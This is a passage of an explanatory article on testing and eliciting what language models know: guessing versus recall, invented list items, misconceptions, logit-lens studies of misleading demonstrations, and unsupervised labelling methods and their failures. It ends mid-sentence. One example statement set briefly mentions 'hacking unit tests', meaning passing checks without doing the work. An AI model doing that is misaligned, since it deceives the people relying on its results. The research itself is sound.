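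In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Right answers received a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and the models had to answer without generating any reasoning first. The researchers removed every test question about a fact covered by a training question. The table shows percent accuracy on Natural Questions.

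| Instruction-tuned model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 46.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22.8 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.4 | 34.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers left Llama slightly worse and raised the other two models by less than 3 points. Such fine-tuning should also teach a model what sort of answer the test accepts, so learning that probably explains little of the gain. Taking a vote over 32 samples from the original models also added little.

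Yang and colleagues then sorted the questions a model had originally got wrong by how often the right answer had appeared in 128 samples before training. The trained model gave the right answer as its greedy answer about 52% of the time when that answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and it still got 6 to 13% of questions right when the answer had never appeared. With 256 samples per question, the original models did nearly as well as the trained ones. This suggests that training mostly turned right answers the models rarely gave into their most likely answers.

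The 6 to 13% figure is the most interesting and the hardest to interpret. The reward never penalised a guess more than a refusal, so the models may also have become better at guessing, and the experiment doesn't distinguish better guesses from recovered facts. The models had also already been instruction-tuned, so some of the recovered answers may be ones that tuning had made rare. No form of training produced a meaningful gain on SimpleQA, a set of hard questions on which the models started at about 4 to 5%.

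If most of the gain is recall, prompting can greatly underestimate what a model has stored. In that case, testing Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions in the original format would have given a score of 30%, even though the weights already held much of the knowledge needed to reach 46%. A better prompt might have closed some of that gap, but the experiment used only one format, so it can't show how much.

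A model's failure to produce a fact is still evidence that it hasn't stored it. The fact is more likely to be missing if the model can't produce it even when continuing the passage where it originally appeared than if the model only fails to answer a bare question. Testers can be nearly certain that a fact is absent only if they know it wasn't in the training data, as with the birthday of a person they invented after the model was trained.

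### How luck can look like knowledge

The first half of Branwen's rule assumes that a model gives the right answer only if it has stored it. Suppose a tester wants the birth year of someone who was born in the twentieth century, and the model has stored nothing about the person. If it picks a year at random from the century, it has a 1% chance of being right. If the tester tries *m* prompts and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one hit is

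$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^m.$$

With 50 prompts, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39. A tester who tried 50 prompts on each of 1,000 such people and counted any hit as a stored fact would report about 395 stored birth years, though the model had stored none. The table gives this chance for other cases.

| Chance of a hit per prompt | 1 prompt | 10 prompts | 50 prompts | 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
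| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The rule works well for answers that are hard to guess. A full date of birth is one of about 36,500 days in a century, and 50 random guesses would find it about 0.14% of the time. The rule is useless for true-or-false judgements, because a single correct answer is almost no evidence that the model has stored the fact.

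Different prompts for the same fact rarely give independent results, because a model tends to repeat the same guess. If that guess is wrong, 50 prompts may produce no hit at all, but if it happens to be right, nearly every prompt will produce it and the agreement will look like solid knowledge. BERT's near-miss with Florence, a safe guess for an Italian composer, shows how this could happen. Requiring most prompts to succeed therefore rules out scattered hits, but not good guesses based on the type of answer.

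### What a claim of presence needs

The tester should choose the number of prompts and the rule for counting a success before seeing any results. The model gets 50 chances at each fact if the tester picks the best of 50 prompts for each fact separately, but only one if the tester uses a single prompt for the whole relation, selected by testing on other facts.

As nost pointed out, a person who keeps improving a prompt adds their own knowledge to the result, so the test no longer measures the model alone. Someone who can see that the answer is Florence may, without noticing, reword the prompt until it hints at Tuscany. The safest arrangement is for the prompt writer not to know the answers. Running the finished prompts with invented subjects will catch hints that slip through.

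Luck can be measured directly by shuffling the answers. The tester keeps all the completions but grades each person's against the birth year of somebody else on the list, excluding anyone born in the same year. Any hits must then be accidental. In an invented example, 60% of people have at least one hit with the right years and 39.5% with the shuffled ones. If *s* is the share of facts that the model has stored, every stored fact produces a hit, and the others do so at the shuffled rate, then

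$$s + (1 - s) \times 0.395 = 0.60, \qquad s = \frac{0.60 - 0.395}{1 - 0.395} \approx 0.34.$$

This correction lowers the estimate from 60% to 34%. It accounts for prompts that aren't independent, because the shuffled grading uses the same completions, but it doesn't account for clues about the particular person. If a name suggests a generation, the model's guesses will fit the right person better than a random one, and the calculation will count the difference as knowledge. Shuffling only among people from the same country and decade removes most of that advantage but leaves a smaller pool to shuffle.

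## False and invented completions

False completions have several causes, and a check that catches one kind can miss another. For example, drawing more samples tends to expose an invented birthday but not a popular misconception.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 invented three birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist. Told to answer only if it knew, the model gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01" in three attempts, all of them wrong. The paper argues that training would lead to such errors even if the training text contained none. For example, suppose that documents always follow "His birthday is" with a date, and that the model has stored nothing about the person. Its best prediction gives each day of the year a probability of about 0.27%. Sampling from this prediction produces a single date, which is wrong more than 99% of the time.

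### Lists that continue past the known items

In a list, the model faces this problem at every item, and it also has to decide when to stop. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, write the probability of a list of items *e*₁ to *e*ₖ after a prompt *s* as

$$P(e_1, \ldots, e_k, \text{stop} \mid s) = P(\text{stop} \mid s, e_1, \ldots, e_k) \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(e_i \mid s, e_1, \ldots, e_{i-1}).$$

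The probability of stopping, like the other factors, is a prediction about text. It depends on how long such lists usually are, so a model can run out of stored names well before the list is likely to end.

*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) examined the internal computations of models as they listed things such as the cities of a country. The models first raised the probability of all the answers they could recall, then lowered it for those already in the list. In an invented example, a model has stored the names of three of a band's five members and gives each a weight of 30, while other plausible names share the remaining 10. Each stored name loses its weight once it is in the list.

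| Next item | Weight of stored names left | Weight of other names | Chance that the next name is a stored one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 60 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The table assumes that the model writes a stored name each time until none are left. After three names, it can only stop or guess, and it will probably guess if every demonstration in the prompt lists five members.

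In this example, accuracy falls even though no error affects a later item. Another common explanation for falling accuracy is that each false item stays in the context and makes later errors more likely. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations on prose in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and automatically checked each statement against Wikipedia and Google results. The share of supported statements fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500. If the longer biographies repeat the shorter ones' facts and have as many facts per word, about 89.5% of the statements in the additional 400 words were supported.

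Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested whether errors spread by falsifying the first sentence and letting the model continue. In one case, they moved Harrison Ford's birth date by a year and a day. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, but rose from 90.8% to 91.2% over everything after the first sentence. The length of the preceding text also made almost no difference. But accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points lower when the model wrote 400 words about one part of a life than when it divided them between two parts. The researchers conclude that the main cause of the errors is a shortage of reliable facts.

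GPT-4o is instruction-tuned, so it may return to accurate text after an error more readily than a base model, whose predictions may shift toward those for a less careful document. An error's effect on later text probably also depends on the kind of error. In Wu and colleagues' lists, invented people made the predictions for real people only slightly worse, while wrong birth years made them much worse.

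*Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) includes a list that shows both patterns. Seven pretrained models continued a passage from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* naming people who had written a monograph in defense of process theism, a view on which events in the world affect God. The prompt contained the first 19 names, and the encyclopedia gives 26 more. Falcon3-10B, the most accurate of the seven, continued like this:

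| Item | Name | In the encyclopedia's list? | Share correct so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delwin Brown | Yes | 100% |
| 2 | David Ray Griffin | Yes | 100% |
| 3 | Hank Keeton | No | 67% |
| 4 | George L. Robinson | No | 50% |
| 5 | George R. Reynolds | No | 40% |
| 6 | Franklin I. Gamwell | Yes | 50% |
| 7 | Alan I. Megill | No | 43% |
| 8 | Roland Faber | Yes | 50% |
| 9 | Catherine Keller | Yes | 56% |

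After three wrong names in a row, the model still gave a correct one. In Falcon3-1B, a much smaller model, "William B. McMillen" was followed immediately by "R. B. W. McMillen", so a wrong item clearly did influence the next one there. These are single samples that the researchers picked as representative, so they can't show how accuracy generally changes with position.

The paper describes the wrong names as non-existent, but some belong to real people. Qwen2.5-7B listed Robert Solomon, a well-known philosopher who worked on other subjects. Two models listed C. Robert Mesle, who has written an introduction to process theology and arguably belongs on the list. A tester who searches for a name therefore also has to check that the person belongs on the list.

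One way to do so is to have the model judge each name in a separate prompt. Chen and colleagues found that models judge single items better than they list them. The models had to pick out the words in a given list that met a rule, such as containing a double letter. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters had an F1 score of 0.60 for judging and 0.26 for listing, and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 0.77 and 0.48. But that task requires no stored facts. Also, when they had a model sample candidates and then verify them, the result was no better than its first list. The yes-or-no check by Khalil and Mourad is more relevant to facts, and it would catch many invented award winners but miss many others.

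Filtering answers by outside evidence can also discard correct ones. When Singhania and colleagues kept only those of BERT's candidates that got hits on the search engine Bing, precision rose, but they lost so many correct answers that the overall score fell to 34.7%, from 47.4% with a simple probability threshold. An easy additional check is to request a list for something that doesn't exist, such as the winners of an invented prize. If the model completes that list just as fluently as the real one, the real list's fluency isn't evidence that it is accurate.

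### Popular misconceptions

Misconceptions tend to recur across samples because the training text repeats them, while invented names tend to change. The best-known test of whether models repeat misconceptions is TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model they tested, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged true answers, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Within most model families, the larger models did worse, apparently because they were better at predicting what people say.

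That trend did not last. In Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose with size, from about 33% for the 7-billion-parameter base model to about 50% for the largest. The questions have been public for five years, so a current base model might score well only because the questions and their answers were in its training data. New questions about other misconceptions would be a better test.

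A wrong answer to such a question could also come from ignorance. To separate the two causes, Lin and colleagues wrote control questions of similar form that had no popular false answer, and the larger models did better on these. A tester can do the same on a small scale. Suppose a model completes a sentence about swallowed chewing gum with the claim that it stays in the stomach for seven years. If the same model completes a sentence about a swallowed cherry stone with the claim that it passes through in a few days, the error about gum probably comes from the popular story rather than from ignorance about digestion.

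Changing the opening of the sentence, for example to "Contrary to popular belief", can also help, but this phrase makes a denial likely whatever follows it. Before treating a denial as evidence of knowledge, the tester should put the same phrase in front of popular beliefs that are true. If the completions deny those too, the phrase has only reversed the model's answers.

### Wrong demonstrations

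An error in the prompt can make a model produce false completions, even on a subject it would otherwise get right. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied where in the network this happens, using 14 text-classification datasets and 11 models, eight of them base models. For each dataset, they compared correct demonstrations with ones whose labels they had consistently swapped, for example by labelling every vegetable "sport".

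With 40 demonstrations, the base model GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate after swapped labels than after correct ones. Random labels lowered accuracy by 15 points, and swapping half of the labels lowered it by 12. The model was at least partly following the swapped labels, since on tasks with more than two labels, its tendency to choose the swapped label doubled as the number of demonstrations grew from 0 to 40.

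A model of this kind processes text in a series of layers, each of which adds to an internal vector. After the last layer, a matrix *W* turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. Halawi and colleagues used a method called the logit lens, which applies the same step early, to the vector *h* after layer ℓ:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell).$$

LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model applies anyway. The result is roughly what the model would have predicted if it had stopped at that layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar after correct and swapped labels. The two accuracies then diverged at nearly the same layer for every dataset. In GPT-J, this was between layers 13 and 14 on all but two.

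When the labels were wrong, the layers after that point made predictions worse, which the researchers call overthinking. The table shows percent accuracy with and without the late layers. The researchers scored each prediction by comparing a label's probability with its typical value across the dataset, which corrects for any general bias towards one label.

| Model | Correct labels, all layers | Correct labels, late layers off | Swapped labels, all layers | Swapped labels, late layers off |
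|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 65.5 | 64.0 | 37.4 | 47.7 |
| GPT2-XL | 54.2 | 53.7 | 42.0 | 44.6 |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.7 | 62.2 | 45.2 | 46.1 |

Only GPT-J improved much. The gain for GPT-NeoX was smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points. Even in GPT-J, a gap of 16 points remained, so much of the harm from the wrong labels occurred before the late layers or in some other way. Newer models were also affected. In Llama 2 7B, stopping after layer 19 beat the full model on all 14 datasets.

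Much of the effect in GPT-J came from attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads in late layers attend to demonstrations similar to the current item and copy their labels. If "tomato" and "garlic" are labeled "sport", these heads make "sport" more likely for "beet". Switching off the five heads that did this most reduced the gap between correct and swapped labels by 38.9% on average, while switching off five random heads had little effect. The researchers had chosen the heads on a toy dataset, so the reduction doesn't come just from fitting the choice of heads to the test data. When only half of the labels were swapped, the average reduction was 15%.

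Halawi and colleagues report one follow-up, in which Belrose and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in more models, including BLOOM-560M. The follow-up used a different lens, which has a trained conversion step for each layer. Halawi and Steinhardt were among its authors, so it wasn't an independent replication.

All of these experiments used classification tasks, and factual recall may work differently. The prompt's wording may also partly protect recall from false examples. In one example from Wu and colleagues, Llama 2 7B still gave Peter Grünberg's birth year correctly after sentences with wrong birth years, but not after a bare list of names and years that were mostly wrong. The sentences said "was born in", so the model didn't have to infer the relation from the years.

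A tester can look for bad demonstrations by removing one at a time, asking the model to complete it given the others, and looking up the correct answer whenever the model's differs from the one in the prompt. This should catch a few errors in a long list, but it won't catch a consistent mistake, because the remaining demonstrations lead the model to repeat it.

### Right answers without the fact

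A correct completion can be misleading about what a model knows. To find out how often this happens, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a second version of LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test by Petroni and colleagues, with the same 41 relations but with every answer equally common within each relation. They compared the larger BERT model's predictions on the two tests.

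| | LAMA | Balanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covered by the five most common right answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Questions covered by BERT's five most common predictions | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Accuracy | 30.4% | 16.5% |

BERT kept predicting the same few popular answers even though they were now rarely right. This suggests that a good part of its score on LAMA came from guessing answers that were common in that test. Some of the drop may instead have occurred because the balanced test contains more obscure places and people, which a model is less likely to have learned about. BERT's score of 16.5% is still about ten times the best score possible from always giving the same answer, so the names in the questions clearly helped it.

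A model can guess an answer from the wording of the prompt alone. Cao and colleagues hid the subject in prompts such as "___ was born in ___" and examined BERT's predictions for the second blank. In more than half of the relations, these predictions had a correlation above 0.6 with those BERT made with the subject included.

This also casts doubt on searches for better prompts. For the city where a person worked, "x used to work in y" scored 11.0% on LAMA, and "x was born in y" scored 40.3%. The second prompt is about birthplace rather than workplace, but it makes BERT favor cities that happen to be common answers in the test. "Is elected" may have worked for a position held for a similar reason. Sometimes the better prompt just has better grammar. For citizenship, "x is y citizen" scored 0% and "x returned to y" scored 43.6%, probably because the first prompt needs "French" when the expected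 answer is "France".

Demonstrations mostly helped BERT give the right type of answer. Ten of them raised accuracy from 30.4% to 36.2%. Among answers of the right type, such as cities, the correct one moved up on 33% of questions, stayed in place on 35% and moved down on 31%. Cao and colleagues tested only models that fill blanks, so these figures don't carry over to base models. The multiple-choice test by Wu and colleagues is better evidence for base models, because lists still outperformed human-written prompts when all the options were of the right type.

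A model can also answer correctly by guessing from a name. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) use the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model may complete with "Sweden" because it has stored the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. They compared what happened inside models on separate sets of examples for exact recall, rules of thumb such as judging by a name, guesswork and ordinary language modeling. Exact recall depended mainly on components in the middle layers, while guesses and rules of thumb depended more on late layers. A researcher with access to a model's internals could use this difference to question a correct answer, though it describes sets of examples and may not show how the model produced a particular answer.

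Without such access, a tester can balance the answers, compare the model only on candidates of the same type, and repeat the prompt with the subject hidden. For Lindgren, the tester can substitute an invented Swedish-sounding name for comparison. Asking for something the name doesn't suggest, such as the town, also helps. If the prompt contains a passage about the subject, blanking out the answer isn't enough. In tests by Cao and colleagues, retrieved passages with the answer blanked out still raised accuracy from 30.4% to 35.7%, mostly where the answer could be inferred from the rest of the passage.

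### Reading completions as beliefs

It is commonly argued that a model that produces a false completion may represent the truth internally and only be imitating a falsehood, although people often describe the completion as something the model believes. Halawi and colleagues started from this argument and conjectured that a model given misleading demonstrations represents the right answer internally but outputs the wrong one.

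Their results support this only in part. In GPT-J, the earlier layers held a better answer than the model's final output. But when the researchers replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on film reviews and mislabeled the demonstrations, the early layers did no better than chance. The better answer may therefore have come from an ordinary association between praise and the word "positive", which later layers overrode, rather than from the model recognizing that the demonstrations were wrong.

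They also argue that the logit lens is stronger evidence than a probe like the one Gekhman and colleagues trained. A probe can often find the right answer in a large vector even if the model never uses it, while the lens decodes the vector the way the model decodes its final layer. This is a fair point, but someone still has to choose which layer to read, and it is hard to see how to do that without some questions whose answers are known.

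The reply also fits some errors better than others. When the prompt contains wrong demonstrations, the model has an answer it would have given without them. When the error is a misconception, the model may give the false answer by default, and its early layers could then favor that answer too. A model that invents a birthday may represent its own uncertainty, since its probability is spread over many dates, but it hasn't stored the true date. A lucky guess is correct even though the model hasn't stored the answer.

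It is also odd to call a completion a belief when it changes with the apparent writer. In the invented Canberra example, the model would have to hold a different belief under each header. The word "belief" becomes more reasonable as the model gives the same answer in more contexts, whether or not the answer is true. If a model repeats the chewing-gum story in an encyclopedia entry, a medical textbook and an exam paper, calling it a false belief is fair shorthand. But the model may just be predicting forum posts accurately if the story appears only there.

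A single correct completion is also limited evidence of knowledge. If a model completes "The total area of Vygozero is" with the right figure, a tester has seen only that the model predicts this figure after these words. The tester can reasonably say that the model knows the area if it also rejects a wrong figure in a separate prompt and correctly ranks the lake between two others of similar size.

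## Few-shot prompts without known answers

Good demonstrations need known answers, which nobody has for questions that people can't answer reliably, such as whether a long proof is sound or whether a program hides an attack that its reviewers missed. A model that knew more than people would be most useful on these questions, but its users, like the diamond's owner in the eliciting latent knowledge problem, would have no reliable way to check its answers.

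Unsupervised elicitation aims to work without human-provided answers. The methods in this section have a base model label unlabeled statements "True" or "False", then use the labels as demonstrations or training data. All the experiments involve choosing between two labels. The same approach would be riskier for a list of birth years, because wrong years can spoil such a list.

### Labels that predict one another

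Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, introduced a method called internal coherence maximization. It searches for a set of labels that the base model finds predictable from one another and that don't contradict each other. For a set *D* of statements *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, the score to maximize is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big) - I(D).$$

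Each term of the sum comes from a prompt that lists all the other labeled statements as demonstrations and ends with *x*ᵢ. *I*(*D*) is the number of contradictions, and α, which the researchers first set to 50, sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions.

They illustrate the idea with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
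3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are automatic checks on a program, and hacking them means passing them without doing the work. Exactly one of the first two statements should be true, and exactly one of the last two. The table shows scores for four possible labelings, using invented probabilities and α = 1.

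| Labels for 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | Sum of logs | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |

The last row would score highest if only predictability counted, because a run of identical labels makes the next one easy to guess. When the researchers dropped the consistency requirement, the labels came out identical almost every time on a test of helpful and harmless replies, but only rarely on TruthfulQA. The second row reverses every label in the first and is just as free of contradictions. It scores lower only because the base model already associates "harmless" with honesty and correct code.

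With thousands of statements, nobody can score every labeling, so the method builds one up step by step:

1. Label a few randomly chosen statements at random.
2. Pick another statement and give it the label that the base model finds more likely after the existing ones.
3. If this creates a contradiction, switch the statements involved to whichever consistent labels score highest.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by Δ, keep it anyway with probability exp(−Δ/*T*).

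The temperature *T* starts at 10 and falls during the search. The search keeps 61% of changes that lower the score by 5 when *T* is 10, and 0.7% when *T* is 1, so it can correct bad labels early on. On TruthfulQA, starting with entirely wrong labels reduced the final accuracy only moderately. The third step matters because, with α at 50, a contradiction lowers the score by no more than a drop of 0.02 in the sum of logs does.

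### How the labels compare with human ones

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on the resulting labels. The model judges proposed solutions to school math problems on GSM8K, proposed answers on TruthfulQA, and which of two replies is more helpful and harmless on Alpaca. The table shows the models' test accuracy, in percent, after training on labels from three sources.

| Test | Reference labels | Coherent labels | GPT-4o's labels |
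|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |

The reference labels on Alpaca are human judgments, so a model trained on them may not perform as well as it could. The researchers also wanted a task on which models clearly outperform people, and chose guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Coherent labels led to 79.7% accuracy on this task, compared with 80.5% for correct labels.

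In 2025, Wen and colleagues also trained chat assistants with rewards from a model that had learned from coherent labels. They reported that one such assistant, built on the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model, outperformed a similar one trained with human labels. In a later experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet, the two kinds of assistant performed equally well on average. The unsupervised one did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

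The researchers say the method finds only concepts already prominent in the base model. For example, searching for coherent labels cannot reveal that a particular person prefers poems about the sun.

One control experiment compared coherent labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. The coherent labels always worked much better as demonstrations for Llama. Their mistakes apparently fit the model's existing concept of the task, so they disrupt its predictions less. This helps accuracy, but it also makes the remaining mistakes hard to detect from the labeled set alone.

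### Simpler ways to label

The search may not be necessary. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues broke the method into its components and tested low-compute versions of them on the same datasets.

The easiest method is to label the demonstrations at random, half "True" and half "False". This works surprisingly well, as it did in the experiments by Min and colleagues. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled demonstration came within a percentage point of correctly labeled ones. On GSM8K, random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points over no demonstrations but levelled off at about 61% with four demonstrations. With correct labels, accuracy kept rising to about 68% with 16. Random labels therefore provided about 10 of the 17 points gained with correct labels. Those 10 must come from showing the model the task and the form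 of the answer, and the other 7 depend on the labels being correct.

Another ingredient is consistency. Suppose a problem has four proposed solutions, and the model's score for each is the log probability of "True" minus that of "False" (invented numbers):

| Proposed answer | Score | Label on its own | Label after enforcing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1.2 | True | True |
| 42 | −0.1 | False | True |
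| 36 | 0.4 | True | False |
| 18 | −0.3 | False | False |

Shrivastava and colleagues marked the highest-scoring solution as true if its score was above zero, along with any others with the same numerical answer, and marked the rest as false. This step requires several candidate answers to the same question, so they used it only on training items. Fine-tuning on labels from this step alone, with no demonstrations, nearly matched fine-tuning on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA.

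The last part of the method is bootstrapping, which uses the model's own predictions as demonstrations. The model first labels some statements without demonstrations. The experimenter picks eight of these predictions, half of them "True", as demonstrations for labeling a new batch, and then uses labels from that batch in a prompt with 128 demonstrations. GSM8K needed at least two rounds to improve much, probably because accuracy there without demonstrations was only about 51%, so the first round's labels were barely better than chance.

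The next table shows the share of the performance gap that each approach closed. For prompts, this is the gap between using no demonstrations and using many correct ones. For fine-tuning, it is the gap between the model before fine-tuning and the model fine-tuned on correct labels. The ranges show how the results varied across datasets.

| Method | Prompts | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
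| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Choosing only the most confident predictions as demonstrations helped TruthfulQA in the first round, but it made little difference after further rounds.

These results weaken the case that the original method works because of mutual predictability, though they don't rule it out. Bootstrapping never calculates mutual predictability, but it probably raises it anyway by choosing each new label in light of the earlier ones. In the comments under *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the forum post announcing the method, the mentor of the follow-up project said they had grown more skeptical that mutual predictability was essential. Another commenter, who was replicating the work, thought that consistency and words like "truthfulness", which indicate what the labels are about, mattered much more.

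### Failed reproduction, cost and leakage

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to rerun the original method with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labeled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers described similar problems.

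Stopping at the peak would have given a respectable result, but finding the peak requires correct labels, which an unsupervised method isn't supposed to use. Because of the failure, the follow-up had to compare its simple methods with the published figures for the coherence method. Those figures came from prompts with the harmful trailing space, so they may somewhat understate how well the original method performs.

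The failed runs make it hard to recommend the method to someone who can't check the labels, though they don't show that the published results were wrong. In recent forum comments (as of June 2026), Jiaxin Wen defends the potential of unsupervised elicitation for tasks beyond human ability but doesn't address the failed reproduction.

The coherence method also takes a lot of compute. Each scoring step runs the model once for every statement labeled so far, so the total number of runs grows with the square of the number of statements. Labeling 256 statements takes at least 256 × 255 / 2 = 32,640 runs, many with long prompts. With Llama 3.1 70B, this took hours on four H200 GPUs, whereas bootstrapping labeled 1,000 statements in about 40 minutes. Wen and colleagues have a version for larger datasets that fine-tunes models on parts of the data instead of using long prompts.

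The TruthfulQA results have a separate problem because the consistency rule leaks information from the answer key. Both teams counted the labels for two answers to the same question as consistent if they matched when the correct labels matched and differed when the correct labels differed. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all listed as wrong, so the rule forces the program to mark all four true or all four false. If the model is confident that London is wrong, the rule also gives the other three the correct label.

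This casts doubt on the 90.9% in the table above, and on the TruthfulQA figures for the simple methods that used the same rule. The leak probably doesn't account for most of the score, because Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately when they removed the consistency rule. The leak can't occur on Alpaca, where the rule is only that one reply can't be both better and worse than the other.

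### Where correct labels pull ahead

The close match with correct labels comes from training sets of about 2,000 examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly 10 more points. Most of the unsupervised methods gained nothing from the additional data, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within two passes through it. Generating all the labels once, before training, prevented this drop but didn't improve accuracy over the smaller set.

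A small training set probably mostly shows the model what the task is, while a large one also teaches it something new. A model's own labels can show it the task but contain little information it didn't already have. The team did not run the coherence method at the larger size, but experiments by Wen and colleagues with Claude 4 Sonnet suggest the same thing. On two difficult sets of comparisons, most of their reward models scored close to chance regardless of the labels they were trained on, while one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

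If the goal is to elicit latent knowledge, falling behind on large datasets isn't a failure. But the claim "as good as training on correct answers" holds only where the model has little to learn from correct answers.

### A feature more prominent than truth

The datasets in these experiments were also convenient because they contained about as many true statements as false ones, every statement had a definite answer, and no other feature stood out more than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) removed these conveniences one at a time.

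They tested prompts with no demonstrations, with random labels and with bootstrapped labels. They also tested probes, including the method by Burns and colleagues, which looks for a direction in a model's internal activations that separates a statement from its negation. Prompts with correct labels showed what was achievable. The first set of tests used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model.

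In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. The researchers added the line "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by one of the two answers chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding odd punctuation to one solution lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the solution's tense lowered it by less than 2.

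Ten points is a large loss here. Suppose a method is normally right 65% of the time. If it always sided with the professor, it would be right 50% of the time, so it can lose only 15 points. If it follows the professor on a random share *s* of the problems and works normally on the rest, a 10-point loss means that

$$65 - 10 = 65(1-s) + 50s, \qquad s = \frac{10}{15} \approx 0.67.$$

It would be deferring to the professor on two problems out of three.

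Other tests used naturally occurring features. LIAR is a collection of political statements, each labeled for accuracy and political leaning. With a prompt for identifying factually correct statements, every method except one group of combined probes produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. This closer match with political leaning is stronger evidence of failure than a low accuracy score alone, since some of the statements probably concern facts that an 8-billion-parameter model never learned.

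For online comments, the competing features were toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked about explicitness, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. Only bootstrapped prompting tracked explicitness more closely, so its results depend on the dataset.

### Mostly one kind of example

Real datasets are often imbalanced. Someone looking for malicious code will have thousands of harmless programs and perhaps no attacks. Canavan and colleagues imitated this with sequences of ten computer commands, where some sequences downloaded and ran dummy malware. They varied the share of safe sequences in the training set and measured the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing would score 0.5.

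When 99 or 100% of the sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 0.75. A probe trained on a different, much easier task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

If bootstrapping requires equal numbers of each label, it can mislabel many examples when one class is rare. The version by Shrivastava and colleagues that keeps the most confident predictions takes 64 "True" and 64 "False" examples from a batch of 512 in each round. If 99% of the batch is safe, it contains about five malicious sequences, so at least 59 of the 64 examples labeled malicious must be mislabeled.

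The command test doesn't isolate the effect of imbalance, though, because scores were already low with equal numbers of safe and malicious sequences. The researchers' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, attributes the low scores to features such as length, but the paper describes the two kinds of sequence as similar in length. The prompt was also a chat template with a long set of instructions, an unusual format for a base model, and this may explain some of the poor results.

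On GSM8K, two of the unsupervised probes did as well or better when every solution in the training set was wrong, but clearly worse when every solution was right. So imbalance doesn't always hurt, and its effect is hard to predict without labels.

### Questions with no definite answer

The third challenge mixes GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score the solutions as clearly true or clearly false and the opinions as somewhere in between. If *G* stands for the scores on mathematics, *P* for the scores on opinions and μ for an average, the measure of relative confidence is

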